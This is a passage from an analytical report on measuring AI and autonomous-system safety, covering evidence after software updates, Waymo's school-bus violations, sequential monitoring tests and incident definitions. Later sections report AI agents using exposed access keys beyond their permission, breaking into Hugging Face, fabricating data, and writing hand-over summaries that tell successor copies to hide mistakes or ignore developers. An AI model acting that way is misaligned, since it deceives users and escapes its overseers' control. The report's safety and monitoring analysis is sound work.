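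P(new version meets the limit) ≥ c + φ − 1.

| Confidence in the old version | Confidence that the new one is no worse | Guaranteed confidence in the new version |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 98% |
| 99% | 90% | 89% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 89.9% |

A longer record for the old version hardly helps in the last row, because the guarantee can never exceed φ. A developer that wants 95% confidence in the new version needs at least 95% confidence in the premise, however long the old version ran.

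Littlewood, Strigini and colleagues have applied conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method already described for self-driving cars, to this problem. They combine an old system's record with an assessor's confidence that its replacement is better, then calculate what the assessor can justifiably believe about the replacement. This requires the assessor to state the assumption that the new system is better, whereas engineers might otherwise just treat the old record as the new system's own.

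Developers can easily overstate φ, the probability that the new version is no worse than the old one, because a good old version is harder to match. Suppose each version has a 50% chance of being good and a 50% chance of being bad, independently of the other. Before anyone runs them, φ is 75%, since the new version is worse only if it is bad and the old one is good. A long clean record then shows that the old version is almost certainly good. The new version now has to be good to match it, so φ falls to about 50%. A developer that kept using 75% would be relying on the old version's record, which in this example provides no evidence about whether the new version is good.

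A good case for φ therefore depends on what the two versions share. If engineers change one line in a sandbox's configuration and can trace everything the change affects, they may reasonably have high confidence. A newly trained language model, however, can behave differently on any input, and a customer who sees the version number move from 4.1 to 4.2 can infer very little about how much has changed.

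Tests can support the premise for common failures. A company could replay 1,000 recorded attempts through the old and new monitors and look only at the cases where the monitors disagree. Suppose the new monitor misses 12 attempts that the old one caught and catches five that the old one missed. If the monitors were equally good, a split at least this unfavourable to the new one would occur about 7% of the time, so this is weak evidence that the new one is worse. But the recorded attempts came from the old agent, and if the company also updates the agent, the new agent may make attempts that look nothing like them.

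When failures are rare, testing the new version doesn't free a developer from relying on the old version's record. If that record rules out a failure rate above one in 100,000, the new version needs about 300,000 tests without a failure to match it, which is as much evidence as the old version had. With a staged release, the developer relies on the old record only for the first small step, and the new version's own record can then replace it.

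### More tasks, new tasks or a higher rate

More failures after an update don't necessarily mean that the system got worse, because the number and mix of tasks may have changed too:

expected failures = Σ (tasks of each kind × failure rate for that kind).

In this invented example, an agent makes two unauthorised attempts per 10,000 coding tasks and 20 per 10,000 web tasks, in both months:

| | First month | Second month |
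|---|---|---|
| Attempts in coding tasks | 18 in 90,000 | 20 in 100,000 |
| Attempts in web tasks | 20 in 10,000 | 200 in 100,000 |
| All attempts | 38 in 100,000 | 220 in 200,000 |
| Attempts per 10,000 tasks | 3.8 | 11 |

The number of attempts has grown almost sixfold. The number of tasks doubled, and the shift towards web tasks multiplied attempts by another 2.9. The agent is no more likely than before to make an attempt in either kind of task. A company that saw only the totals might discount its old record or retrain the agent, when the better response would be to strengthen the barriers around web browsing.

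How much old evidence counts depends on what changed. If only the number of tasks changes, the per-task record still counts in full. If the mix of tasks changes, analysts should keep a separate record for each kind of task and weight the records by the new mix. They should discount a record when the system has changed or when tasks of the same kind have become harder.

When a system takes on a new kind of task, it has no safety record for that task. Waymo's cars were capable of driverless freeway driving by 2026, and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 3,871 of them in a recall that year. InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis* says they were recalled because cars had entered closed construction zones on freeways and driven through them at freeway speeds. Cars almost never face that hazard in city driving, so millions of safe city miles could not have shown how often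 it would happen.

### Did Waymo's school bus fix work?

Waymo's repeated failures to stop for school buses can help test how much past evidence counts after a software change, because public documents date the changes and many of the failures. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its stop signals on. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta, Georgia, stopped for a school bus with its signals on, then drove around it near students who were getting off. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles that July and was adding about two million a week.

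According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), its cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do, and the software began to classify some stopped Waymo cars as being in a school bus's way. Those cars drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. Waymo says this behaviour appeared only with that release, which it deployed widely in mid-September. For this behaviour, the assumption that a new version is no worse than the last was false, and there was no warning of the problem in the 100 million miles driven beforehand.

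Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles, or about 1.5 a week, and complained in a letter that five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates all 19 between 19 August and 14 November, so the last five happened during the rollout, when some cars may still have had the old software.

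*Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the district had recorded 23 violations by late January 2026, so four came after the rollout. One was on 1 December, according to Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, lists two more, on 12 and 14 January, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

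The table compares the weekly rates in Austin before the fix with those from 18 November to 23 January. The ranges assume that violations are independent, and the holiday adjustment assumes three weeks without school.

| Treatment of the rollout and holidays | Before | After | Rate after ÷ rate before | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout counts as before | 19 in 12.6 weeks | 4 in 9.6 weeks | 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.83 |
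| Rollout left out | 14 in 11.1 weeks | 4 in 9.6 weeks | 0.33 | 0.08 to 1.06 |
| Rollout and holidays left out | 14 in 11.1 weeks | 4 in 6.6 weeks | 0.48 | 0.12 to 1.54 |
| Rollout counts as after | 14 in 11.1 weeks | 9 in 11.4 weeks | 0.63 | 0.24 to 1.56 |

The rate fell in every row, but the fall is statistically significant at the 5% level only in the first, which is the most favourable to Waymo. The third row, which seems the fairest, suggests that the rate roughly halved, but the data are also consistent with a fall of nearly 90% or a rise of about 50%. The count is also uncertain, because CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* puts the January total at two dozen or more.

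Weeks are also a poor measure of exposure. If Waymo had more cars in Austin in January than in September, the incident rate per encounter with a stopped bus fell further than the table shows. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the data needed for a proper comparison, including how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus and which software version it was running at each incident.

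The counts before and after at least came from a similar source, the buses' cameras. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported a violation, and the district found the violations only when the Atlanta incident prompted it to review its footage.

Excluding the rollout, the estimated rate is 0.87 violations a week if all the data are pooled, 0.73 if the earlier data get half weight, and 0.42 if they are dropped. Waymo would naturally prefer the lowest figure, but justifying it requires assuming that the fix worked, which is what the data are supposed to show. A sensible regulator would give a good record less weight soon after an update but keep counting a bad one until there is enough new evidence to replace it.

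Waymo attributed 12 citations to the recalled fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, so at least seven of Austin's 19 violations were not among them. Some violations date from the first week of classes in August, weeks before Waymo widely deployed the faulty release. The older software, or something else about how the cars handled buses, was probably causing violations too.

In the 12 January violation, the car stopped for the bus and sent a remote worker the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. A change to how the software treats blocked buses would not have prevented this.

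The recalled fault may well have stopped. Waymo's recall report, dated 10 December, lists no citations caused by the fault after the rollout. If the rate of these citations had stayed the same, the chance of none between 18 November and 10 December would be about 1%, or 4% if Thanksgiving week is excluded. This evidence depends on Waymo's own classification of each violation, and a company under investigation has an interest in attributing new violations to something else.

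On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix for school bus violations was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had finished installing the fix. The fix therefore did not end the violations, but it may have made them less frequent. The period after the fix contains roughly 36 school weeks, compared with about 13 before, so an unchanged rate would put about three-quarters of the incidents after the fix. If only slightly more than half came after it, the rate fell by almost two-thirds.

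Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026, a period of about 20 school weeks. At the rate in the table's third row, Austin alone would have issued about 12 citations in that time. Even at the bottom of the 95% range for that rate, the chance of seeing none would be about 4%. If Waymo's claim is right and the district was still checking its footage and issuing citations as before, the rate has almost certainly fallen since January. The November 2025 fix can't explain a fall that came months later, so more likely causes are further changes to the software, to remote assistance or to where and when the cars drive.

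## How can a monitor tell a harmful change from chance?

A company that tracks error rates needs an alarm rule with a known false alarm rate. Ordinary significance tests don't provide one if the company keeps repeating them.

### Why daily checks raise false alarms

Suppose a company tests every morning whether its agent's error rate has risen above 1%, using only the previous day's outputs. The test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If nothing ever changes and the days are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm after n days is:

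1 − 0.95^n.

The chance of at least one false alarm is 51% after two weeks and 79% after a month. The 5% figure was correct for a single test scheduled in advance, but the company keeps testing until something looks wrong.

False alarms still accumulate over repeated tests when each test uses all the data collected so far, but more slowly than when each uses only one day's worth. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated 1,000 sequences in which the true average never changed and tested them with a standard confidence bound set to a 10% error rate. The false alarm rate was about 10% when they checked each sequence once, but it soon passed 10% when they rechecked after every observation.

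The same mistake occurs in the monitoring of language models. Many companies use a strong language model to score their product's answers, and they need to know whether its scores still match human scores. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) tested what the paper describes as the usual industry practice of comparing recent scores with human ones at the 5% level after each new observation. This raised a false alarm on 75% of the streams in which nothing changed. In streams with a real change, 16 of the 60 detections came before the change.

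One remedy is to divide the 5% chance of a false alarm among all the tests the company will ever run. The shares have to shrink quickly for an endless series to add up to 5%. Under one common scheme, the hundredth test gets only about 0.0003%, so raising an alarm takes overwhelming evidence. This is stricter than necessary because successive tests share most of their data, so their false alarms tend to occur together.

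### A test that can run after every output

A sequential test is designed for repeated checking. Suppose the company tolerates an error rate of 1% and worries that the rate has risen to 3%. It starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each output:

- An error multiplies the score by 0.03 / 0.01 = 3.
- A correct output multiplies it by 0.97 / 0.99, or about 0.98.

Each factor is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the observation at a 3% error rate divided by its probability at a 1% error rate. The company raises an alarm if the score ever reaches 20. After 100 outputs, the score would be about 0.4 with one error, 3.7 with three, and 35 with five.

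If the true rate is exactly 1%, the score has no tendency to grow on average:

0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × (0.97 / 0.99) = 1.

The score is then like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and makes only fair bets. If the gambler had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, stopping there would leave them with more than $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. With an alarm at 20, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the company monitors and however often it looks. Jean Ville proved the general result in 1939. In this example the chance is about 3.5%, because the score usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it.

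The guarantee requires only that the chance of an error on each output is at most 1%, given everything that came before, so the outputs don't have to be independent. This matters for agents, whose errors often come in clusters.

To estimate the detection delay, divide the logarithm of 20 by the average growth of the score's logarithm per output. At a true rate of 3%:

ln 20 / (0.03 × ln 3 + 0.97 × ln(0.97 / 0.99)) ≈ 3.00 / 0.0132 ≈ 230 outputs.

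The jump past 20 adds a little, so the true average is closer to 260. Other error rates give very different delays:

| True error rate | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1% or less | At most a 5% chance of ever raising an alarm |
| 2% | Alarm after about 1,700 outputs on average |
| 3% | Alarm after about 260 |
| 10% | Alarm after about 40 |

At error rates below about 1.8%, the score tends to shrink, so the company might never find out that its rate is well above the 1% it tolerates. These methods generally detect large changes faster than small ones. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that its method's expected detection delay is shorter the more the model's average loss has risen.

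The 5% limit applies to each score separately, so a company with 20 scores, perhaps one for each type of task, should expect up to one false alarm among them. It can limit the overall chance of a false alarm to 5% by raising each score's threshold from 20 to 400. At a 3% error rate, this less than doubles the number of outputs each score needs to reach the threshold, from about 260 to about 490. But those outputs take longer to collect, because each type of task gets only a fraction of the traffic.

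### Harmful shifts and harmless ones

Many monitors test for any change in the inputs, because inputs are available immediately and nobody has to check the model's answers. With enough traffic, such a monitor will nearly always detect a change, but the change may be harmless. For example, customers ask different questions in December than in June, and a model may answer both equally well.

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that a monitor should ignore such changes and raise an alarm only if they increase the model's risk, meaning its average loss. The loss can simply be 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Their test compares the risk in use with the risk measured before release:

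1. Test the model on labelled examples before release, and calculate an upper confidence bound U on its risk.
2. Choose a tolerance ε for how much worse the model may become.
3. As labels arrive during use, keep updating a lower confidence bound L on the average risk so far. The bound has to be valid at all times at once, like the running score.
4. Raise an alarm if L > U + ε.

If the allowed chance of a false alarm is 5%, each bound can be given 2.5%. The test works with any model and any distribution of losses, as long as the losses have a fixed maximum. It also works when the data keep changing during use, but that version assumes that observations are independent. The test needs correct labels for at least some outputs.

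Uncertainty about the model's original performance makes the test less sensitive. In one of Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 examples gave an upper bound about 2.5 percentage points above the measured error rate. With a tolerance of 5 points, the lower bound on the error rate in use therefore had to be 7.5 points above the original measurement to raise an alarm. A developer can narrow the 2.5-point gap by testing the model on more examples before release.

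Their experiments with images show why it is better to measure harm directly. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits, then tested it on digits that were blurred, shifted sideways or crossed by a zigzag line. They set the tolerance at a 10-point rise in errors. Only the shifted digits were consistently harmful, even though people would probably find them the easiest to read. In a second experiment with photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. A monitor that looked for changes in the images could have raised an alarm in all of these cases.

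### How a long average hides a late decline

Podkopaev and Ramdas's test for changing data tracks the running risk, which is the average risk over all outputs since monitoring began. Like a pooled estimate of a barrier's failure rate, this average responds slowly to change after a long good record.

Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of its first 10,000 outputs and on 5% from then on, and the alarm limit is 2%. The running risk passes the limit after m further outputs, where:

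(100 + 0.05m) / (10,000 + m) = 0.02, so m ≈ 3,300.

After 100,000 good outputs, detecting a harmful change would take another 33,000 outputs, even with a perfect measurement of the running risk. A real test would take longer because it also has to allow for uncertainty.

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current risk instead. Their null hypothesis is that the expected loss is at or below a limit ε at every step, given the past. Each observed loss z, between 0 and 1, multiplies the score by:

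1 + λ(z − ε).

Here λ is the size of the bet against the null hypothesis. With ε = 0.01 and λ = 2.02, the factors are 3 and 0.98, as in the earlier example. Timans and colleagues let λ vary, betting more when recent losses have been steady and well above the limit, so no one has to guess the new error rate in advance. The false alarm guarantee still holds if each bet depends only on earlier observations.

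They compared this method with an alarm that sounds when a moving average passes the limit. The risk limit and the tolerated false alarm rate were both 10%, and one labelled observation arrived at each step. In each experiment they ran about 100 versions of the model with different decision thresholds, 50 times each.

| Data and window | Method | Average delay in steps | Versions with a false alarm rate above 10% |
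|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs with a growing share of unfamiliar images, 50 steps | Moving average | 77 | 71% |
| | Betting score | 349 | 0% |
| Satellite images from later years, 365 steps | Moving average | 137 | 3% |
| | Betting score | 239 | 0% |
| Readings from a decaying ship's turbine, 50 steps | Moving average | 146 | 9% |
| | Betting score | 394 | 0% |

The moving average looks much faster than it is because alarms that came before the risk passed the limit count as negative delays. The betting score was slower but had no false alarms in these tests. By the rule of three, though, no false alarms in 50 runs is consistent with a false alarm rate of up to 6% for any one version.

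Testing the current risk only partly solves the problem of detecting late changes. In the worked example, 1,000 outputs at a 1% error rate typically shrink the score to about 1/10,000. If the rate then rises to 3%, the score starts its climb from this low value, and the average detection delay grows from 260 outputs to about 960. Timans and colleagues show that the worst-case delay of their method also grows with the time before the change.

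Restarting the test fixes this. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a standard conversion that starts a new test at every step and raises an alarm when any of them does. With a fixed bet, this amounts to resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. However, the company loses its lifetime guarantee, because a monitor that keeps restarting will eventually raise a false alarm. The guarantee is now only that the average time to a false alarm is at least as many outputs as the alarm threshold. A threshold of 20 would therefore be nearly useless. With a threshold of 10,000, the average wait for a false alarm is at least 10,000 outputs, and a rise to 3% takes at most about 730 outputs to detect on average, however late it comes.

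The restarting version seems the better choice for a system that will run for years, because a company can tolerate an occasional false alarm but shouldn't accept a monitor that gets slower to detect a harmful change with every month of good performance. Discounting and state-space models also give recent data more weight, but they need a separately calibrated alarm threshold.

### When nobody has checked the answers

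All of these tests require knowing which outputs were wrong. For a language model, this often means paying someone to read them. If the company checks one output in 100, the model has to produce 26,000 outputs in actual use before the company has checked the 260 in the worked example.

A second model can label outputs cheaply, but it makes its own mistakes. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a small number of true labels to correct a large number of model-generated ones:

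estimated error rate = judge's rate on the unlabelled outputs + (true rate − judge's rate on the labelled outputs).

For example, suppose a judge model marks 6% of 1,500 unlabelled outputs as errors. People check another 100 outputs and find five errors, while the judge marks eight of the same 100. The judge is overcounting by about 3 points, so the corrected estimate is 6% + (5% − 8%) = 3%. A bad judge makes this estimate less precise, but it is still right on average. The method gives the judge's labels less weight when past data show that they aren't helping.

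Zhang and colleagues used these estimates in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test. At each step, the monitor received one true label and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the total false alarm budget was 25%. In the first experiment, an image classifier received increasingly noisy pictures. In the second, Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model, answered questions that became harder from step 200.

| | Image classifier | Question answering |
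|---|---|---|
| Risk passes the limit | Step 600 | Step 280 |
| Alarm with true labels only | About step 800 | About step 530 |
| Alarm with both kinds of label | About step 760 | About step 500 |

The extra labels cut the delay by 20% in the first experiment and 12% in the second. When GPT-4.1 was the judge and the method adjusted how much it relied on the judge, the alarm in the second experiment came at about step 450. The false alarm rate for question answering stayed below its target of 15% throughout. A competing method that used no true labels never raised an alarm in the image experiment. Such methods also need assumptions about the model's errors that are hard to check.

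These gains are useful but modest for 15 extra judgements per step. They would probably be smaller still for rare errors, where they depend heavily on how often the judge flags correct outputs. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and a judge catches 60% of the errors but also flags 2% of the correct outputs. Most of its flags would be false, and even with unlimited unlabelled data it would reduce the variance of the estimate by only 13%, the same benefit as having people check 15% more outputs. If the judge flagged only 0.1% of correct outputs, it would help about as much as doubling the number of human checks.

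The guarantee also requires the labelled and unlabelled outputs at each step to come from the same distribution. The company can meet this condition by labelling a random sample, but not by labelling only the outputs that customers complain about. Zhang and colleagues' method also monitors the running risk, so it too is slow to detect a change after a long good record.

A supplier may update the judge model without notice, and the product's scores can then fall even though the product hasn't changed. Zhang and colleagues' method can handle this because it keeps comparing the current judge with fresh human labels. But many companies have no steady supply of human labels and treat a strong judge's verdicts as the truth.

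Li solves this by keeping a fixed set of human-scored examples and having the current judge rescore them at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect these examples, so if the gap between the judge's scores and the human scores changes, the judge must have changed. Li runs one sequential test on the product and another on this gap. When both raise alarms within a set window, he attributes them to a change in the judge.

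In his experiments, the tests correctly identified an unannounced switch from one Gemini model to another in all 60 runs. They also correctly identified the judge as the source of the change in 110 of the 120 runs in which he had given the judge stricter instructions. But if the product and the judge get worse at the same time, the rule identifies only the judge. When that happens, a company can't tell from the result whether the product also got worse, so it should repair the judge and retest the product.

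Li also found that pooling topics can hide a decline in one of them. In a test with a mild decline, a single score for all topics never detected it, even when the strong judge checked 30% of outputs. Separate scores for each topic detected it with the same amount of checking.

### Watching a single agent run

A monitor can also check whether a single agent run is going wrong. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies sequential testing to the scores from a verifier, a model that rates each step an agent takes. It uses past runs with known outcomes to estimate how much more likely the scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. It then sets the alarm threshold from the highest values this ratio reached in successful runs.

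They tested the method on six sets of maths problems and questions, with three different agents. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, with a tolerated false alarm rate of 40%:

| Method | Failed runs caught | Successful runs wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier's raw score | 84% | 60% |
| Raw score with a corrected threshold | 36% | 12% |
| E-valuator | 78% | 31% |

On a set of maths problems, with a tolerated rate of 30%, E-valuator took 5.5 steps on average to reject a failed run, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

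These false alarm rates may be acceptable for saving computing time, but they're far too high for calling in a human. At a million runs a month, even a 1% false alarm rate means up to 10,000 needless interruptions. A tighter limit also needs more data. For 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1%, the method needs at least 299 successful past runs, consistent with the rule of three. The guarantee assumes that new runs resemble the past ones, so it can fail after an update to the agent. A company would need a separate test across many runs to detect that kind of change.

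Detection delays from different studies are hard to compare, partly because researchers define them differently. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which covers maths reasoning and harmful conversations, measures delay as the fraction of steps completed before a correct alarm, averaged only over the unsafe sequences that the monitor catches. If a monitor catches only the obvious half of unsafe conversations, each a fifth of the way through, its average delay is 20%. A second monitor that catches the same half just as early, and the rest four-fifths of the way through, has an average delay of 50%, even though it is better because it misses none. A delay figure is therefore of little use without the share of unsafe cases that the monitor missed.

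### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

Hospitals have faced these problems for years. Hundreds of American hospitals have used a model from the software company Epic to warn staff about patients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) checked the model against 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, but at Michigan it did so 63% of the time. The model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases.

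Part of that gap may come from different definitions of sepsis rather than from deterioration. The arrival of COVID-19 was a more obvious change in conditions. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the three weeks before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the three weeks after it. Daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%, and the share of patients with an alert rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson and colleagues, 2021).

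The rise in alerts showed that conditions had changed, but not how much less accurate the model had become. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker and some of the extra alerts were probably correct. To tell the correct alerts from the false ones, a hospital needs to know which patients had sepsis, and staff may not find that out until days later. Turning off the model was still sensible, because nurses and doctors had to deal with the alerts immediately.

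Regulators and hospital bodies have since asked for more monitoring. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration encouraged makers of AI medical devices to plan how they would track performance after release. In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI published voluntary guidance that asks hospitals to keep checking the quality of the AI tools they use. A good monitoring plan would also state the tolerated rise in errors, the false alarm rate and the expected detection delay, because without those figures a hospital can't tell whether a lack of alarms means the tool is still working well.

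### Common errors and rare severe ones

Sequential tests work well for errors that happen every day. The table applies the same test to common errors and to rare severe failures, such as an agent deleting a customer's records. In both cases, the true rate is three times the tolerated rate.

| | Common errors | Severe failures |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated rate | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 |
| True rate | 3 in 100 | 3 in 100,000 |
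| Average number of checked outputs before the alarm | 260 | 260,000 |
| Failures among those outputs | 8 | 8 |
| Time needed at 100 checks a day | 3 days | 7 years |

The test needs about eight failures to raise an alarm in either case. A company might accept eight minor errors to learn that a model has got worse, but not eight deleted databases. If the company checks only one output in 100 and nobody reports the failures, nearly 800 severe failures will have happened by the time of the alarm.

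A test designed to detect a much larger rise can raise an alarm after a single severe failure. If the suspected rate is 100 times the tolerated one, a failure multiplies the score by 100, so one failure within about the first 1,600 outputs is enough for an alarm. But such a test is unlikely to detect a threefold rise.

The overall error rate can also improve while severe failures become more common. Suppose an update cuts common errors from 3% to 2% but raises severe failures from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. The overall error rate falls by almost a third. Giving severe failures enough weight in the loss would make the average loss rise, but detection would still be slow because there would be just as few severe failures to count.

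The company can do better by testing its barriers than by counting accidents. Suppose its agents make 30 unauthorised attempts a month, and the share that its monitor misses rises from 5% to 15%. If the sandbox logs every attempt that gets past the monitor, the company can count the misses without labelling attempts separately. A sequential test on the miss rate would raise an alarm after about 50 attempts, including about seven misses, which would take less than two months. Those misses would do no harm as long as the sandbox blocked the attempts. The test can't detect a rise in failures that bypass both the monitor and the sandbox's log, so the company would still have to rely on accident counts for those.

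## Which events are precursors in AI systems?

An event is a precursor only in relation to a particular accident. For reactors, the NRC uses core damage as that accident, which could happen at any plant and analysts can recognise. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, but these categories are too broad to mark the end of an accident sequence.

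For an AI agent, a more usable end point is a break-in, where the agent gets into an outside organisation's systems without permission. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. That event was an accident if the end point is a break-in, but a precursor if the end point is lasting damage to the outside organisation. Analysts therefore have to choose the end point before they start counting precursors.

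### Initiating events, degraded barriers and changed conditions

An initiating event happens when an agent exceeds its authorisation. On 15 May 2026, an internal OpenAI model working on a request for earnings figures looked for access keys that strangers had left exposed in public code, and tried them. One worked but gave access only to descriptive data, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri*. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that the model then made up the figures and presented them as data from the requested source.

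A degraded barrier is a safeguard that works less well than the developer believes, whether or not an agent has tested it. Some tests at the AI company Anthropic lacked a barrier altogether. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents*, by an executive at a security company, explains that Anthropic and an evaluation partner misunderstood each other. The test machines were connected to the live internet, but the models had been told they were in an offline simulation. Anyone who had noticed the connection could have raised the risk estimate before an agent did anything.

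A changed condition alters the chance of a failure, even though nothing has failed. Examples include new tools, longer tasks and wider access. OpenAI, for example, gave models live internet access during some of their training and later turned it off. Companies can easily record such changes because they make most of them and know the dates.

Some signals can help reviewers find precursors even though they don't belong in an event tree. A user's annoyance, for example, is not a step towards a break-in. But OpenAI has models search past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, for signs that the user's mood got worse, and it found that these conversations are about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. If 1% of other conversations contained a violation, about 2% of the flagged ones would, and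 about 98% would contain none.

### When the monitor gets weaker

A monitor can become less reliable without any accident, and the first visible effect may be that the system looks safer.

Agents on long tasks write summaries of their work so that a fresh copy of the model can continue from them. OpenAI monitors these summaries, and while training GPT-5.6 Sol it found some that contained instructions for the next copy to hide mistakes. In one, an agent that couldn't find some historical data proposed making up plausible values and telling the user only if asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected this kind of behaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from Sol's training and 0.27% of those from the training of its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

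That eightfold fall may reflect a real improvement or a difference in how well the monitor detects bad summaries from each model, since both figures count detections. If the monitor caught 80% of the bad summaries from Sol and 10% of those from Astra, the true rate would be about 2.7% for both. On 18 July 2026, an unreleased model from the Astra family also wrote 27 summaries containing instructions unrelated to its task, including one telling the next copy to ignore the developer's messages. OpenAI discovered this on 9 August.

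The same problem arises when a new model's reasoning is harder to follow. Suppose agents attempt 100 unauthorised actions a month, and the monitor misses 10 of them. After an update, the agents make the same number of attempts, but the monitor misses 30. If the other barriers work as before, the risk has tripled. But alarms fall from 90 to 70, so a company that counts alarms would conclude that its agents are behaving better.

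A company can check whether its monitor misses more cases after an update by testing it on cases whose answers the company already knows, but small tests give weak evidence. If the monitor misses 3 of 30 planted cases before the update and 9 of 30 after it, an increase at least this large would arise by chance about 5% of the time if the true miss rate had not changed.

### What counts as a control incident

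On 16 October 2026, three US agencies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while organisations train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices use the term "super intelligence" (SI) instead of artificial intelligence because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to do so, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

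The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines a control incident as one in which one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise a policy, control or security measure. The operator must have imposed that measure, explicitly or implicitly, to limit the task or keep the agent under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. A control near-miss is an event that did not become an incident but carried a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

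These terms don't line up with those of safety engineering, because a control incident need not harm anyone:

| Event | Under the US practices | In an event tree |
|---|---|---|
| An agent tries a forbidden login and the sandbox blocks it | Probably a near-miss | Initiating event, stopped by a barrier |
| An agent gets out of its sandbox and harms nobody | Control incident | Near miss |
| An agent follows commands that an attacker planted in a web page | Neither | Initiating event |
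| A monitor is offline for a week and no agent misbehaves | Perhaps a near-miss | Degraded barrier |
| An agent gains access to email | Neither | Changed condition |

The third row is the most disputed. TechRadar calls the exclusion of attacker-directed actions a blind spot. In Lebanon24's *تحذير أميركي.. ماذا لو خرج الذكاء الاصطناعي عن السيطرة؟*, an expert at another security company objects that investigators often don't know at the start of an incident why an agent acted.

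Analysts should probably use both kinds of event to estimate risk, but for different purposes. A sandbox has to contain a hijacked agent as well as one that strays by itself, so both provide evidence about how often the sandbox fails. Analysts should separate them when estimating how often attempts occur, because the rate of uninstructed attempts depends largely on the model, while the rate of hijackings depends on attackers. NIST may also write guidance on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

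OpenAI had published its own scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a month earlier, on 16 September. It covers misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developer intended, and came with reports on six cases. Any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment staff decide whether to disclose it. A separate category covers complex investigations involving third parties and would have included the Hugging Face break-in, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*.

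OpenAI plans to develop more objective criteria with other developers, outside researchers and regulators, as The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports. Until it does, the framework is better suited to publishing informative cases than to counting precursors, because two reviewers at OpenAI could disagree about a case without either misapplying the framework. The NRC's programme applies a numerical threshold, so two analysts with the same model of a plant should usually agree on whether an event counts.

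### OpenAI's agents in 2026

In three OpenAI events between spring and July 2026, agents acted on outside systems without authorisation. The exposed-key case of 15 May occurred during the same period.

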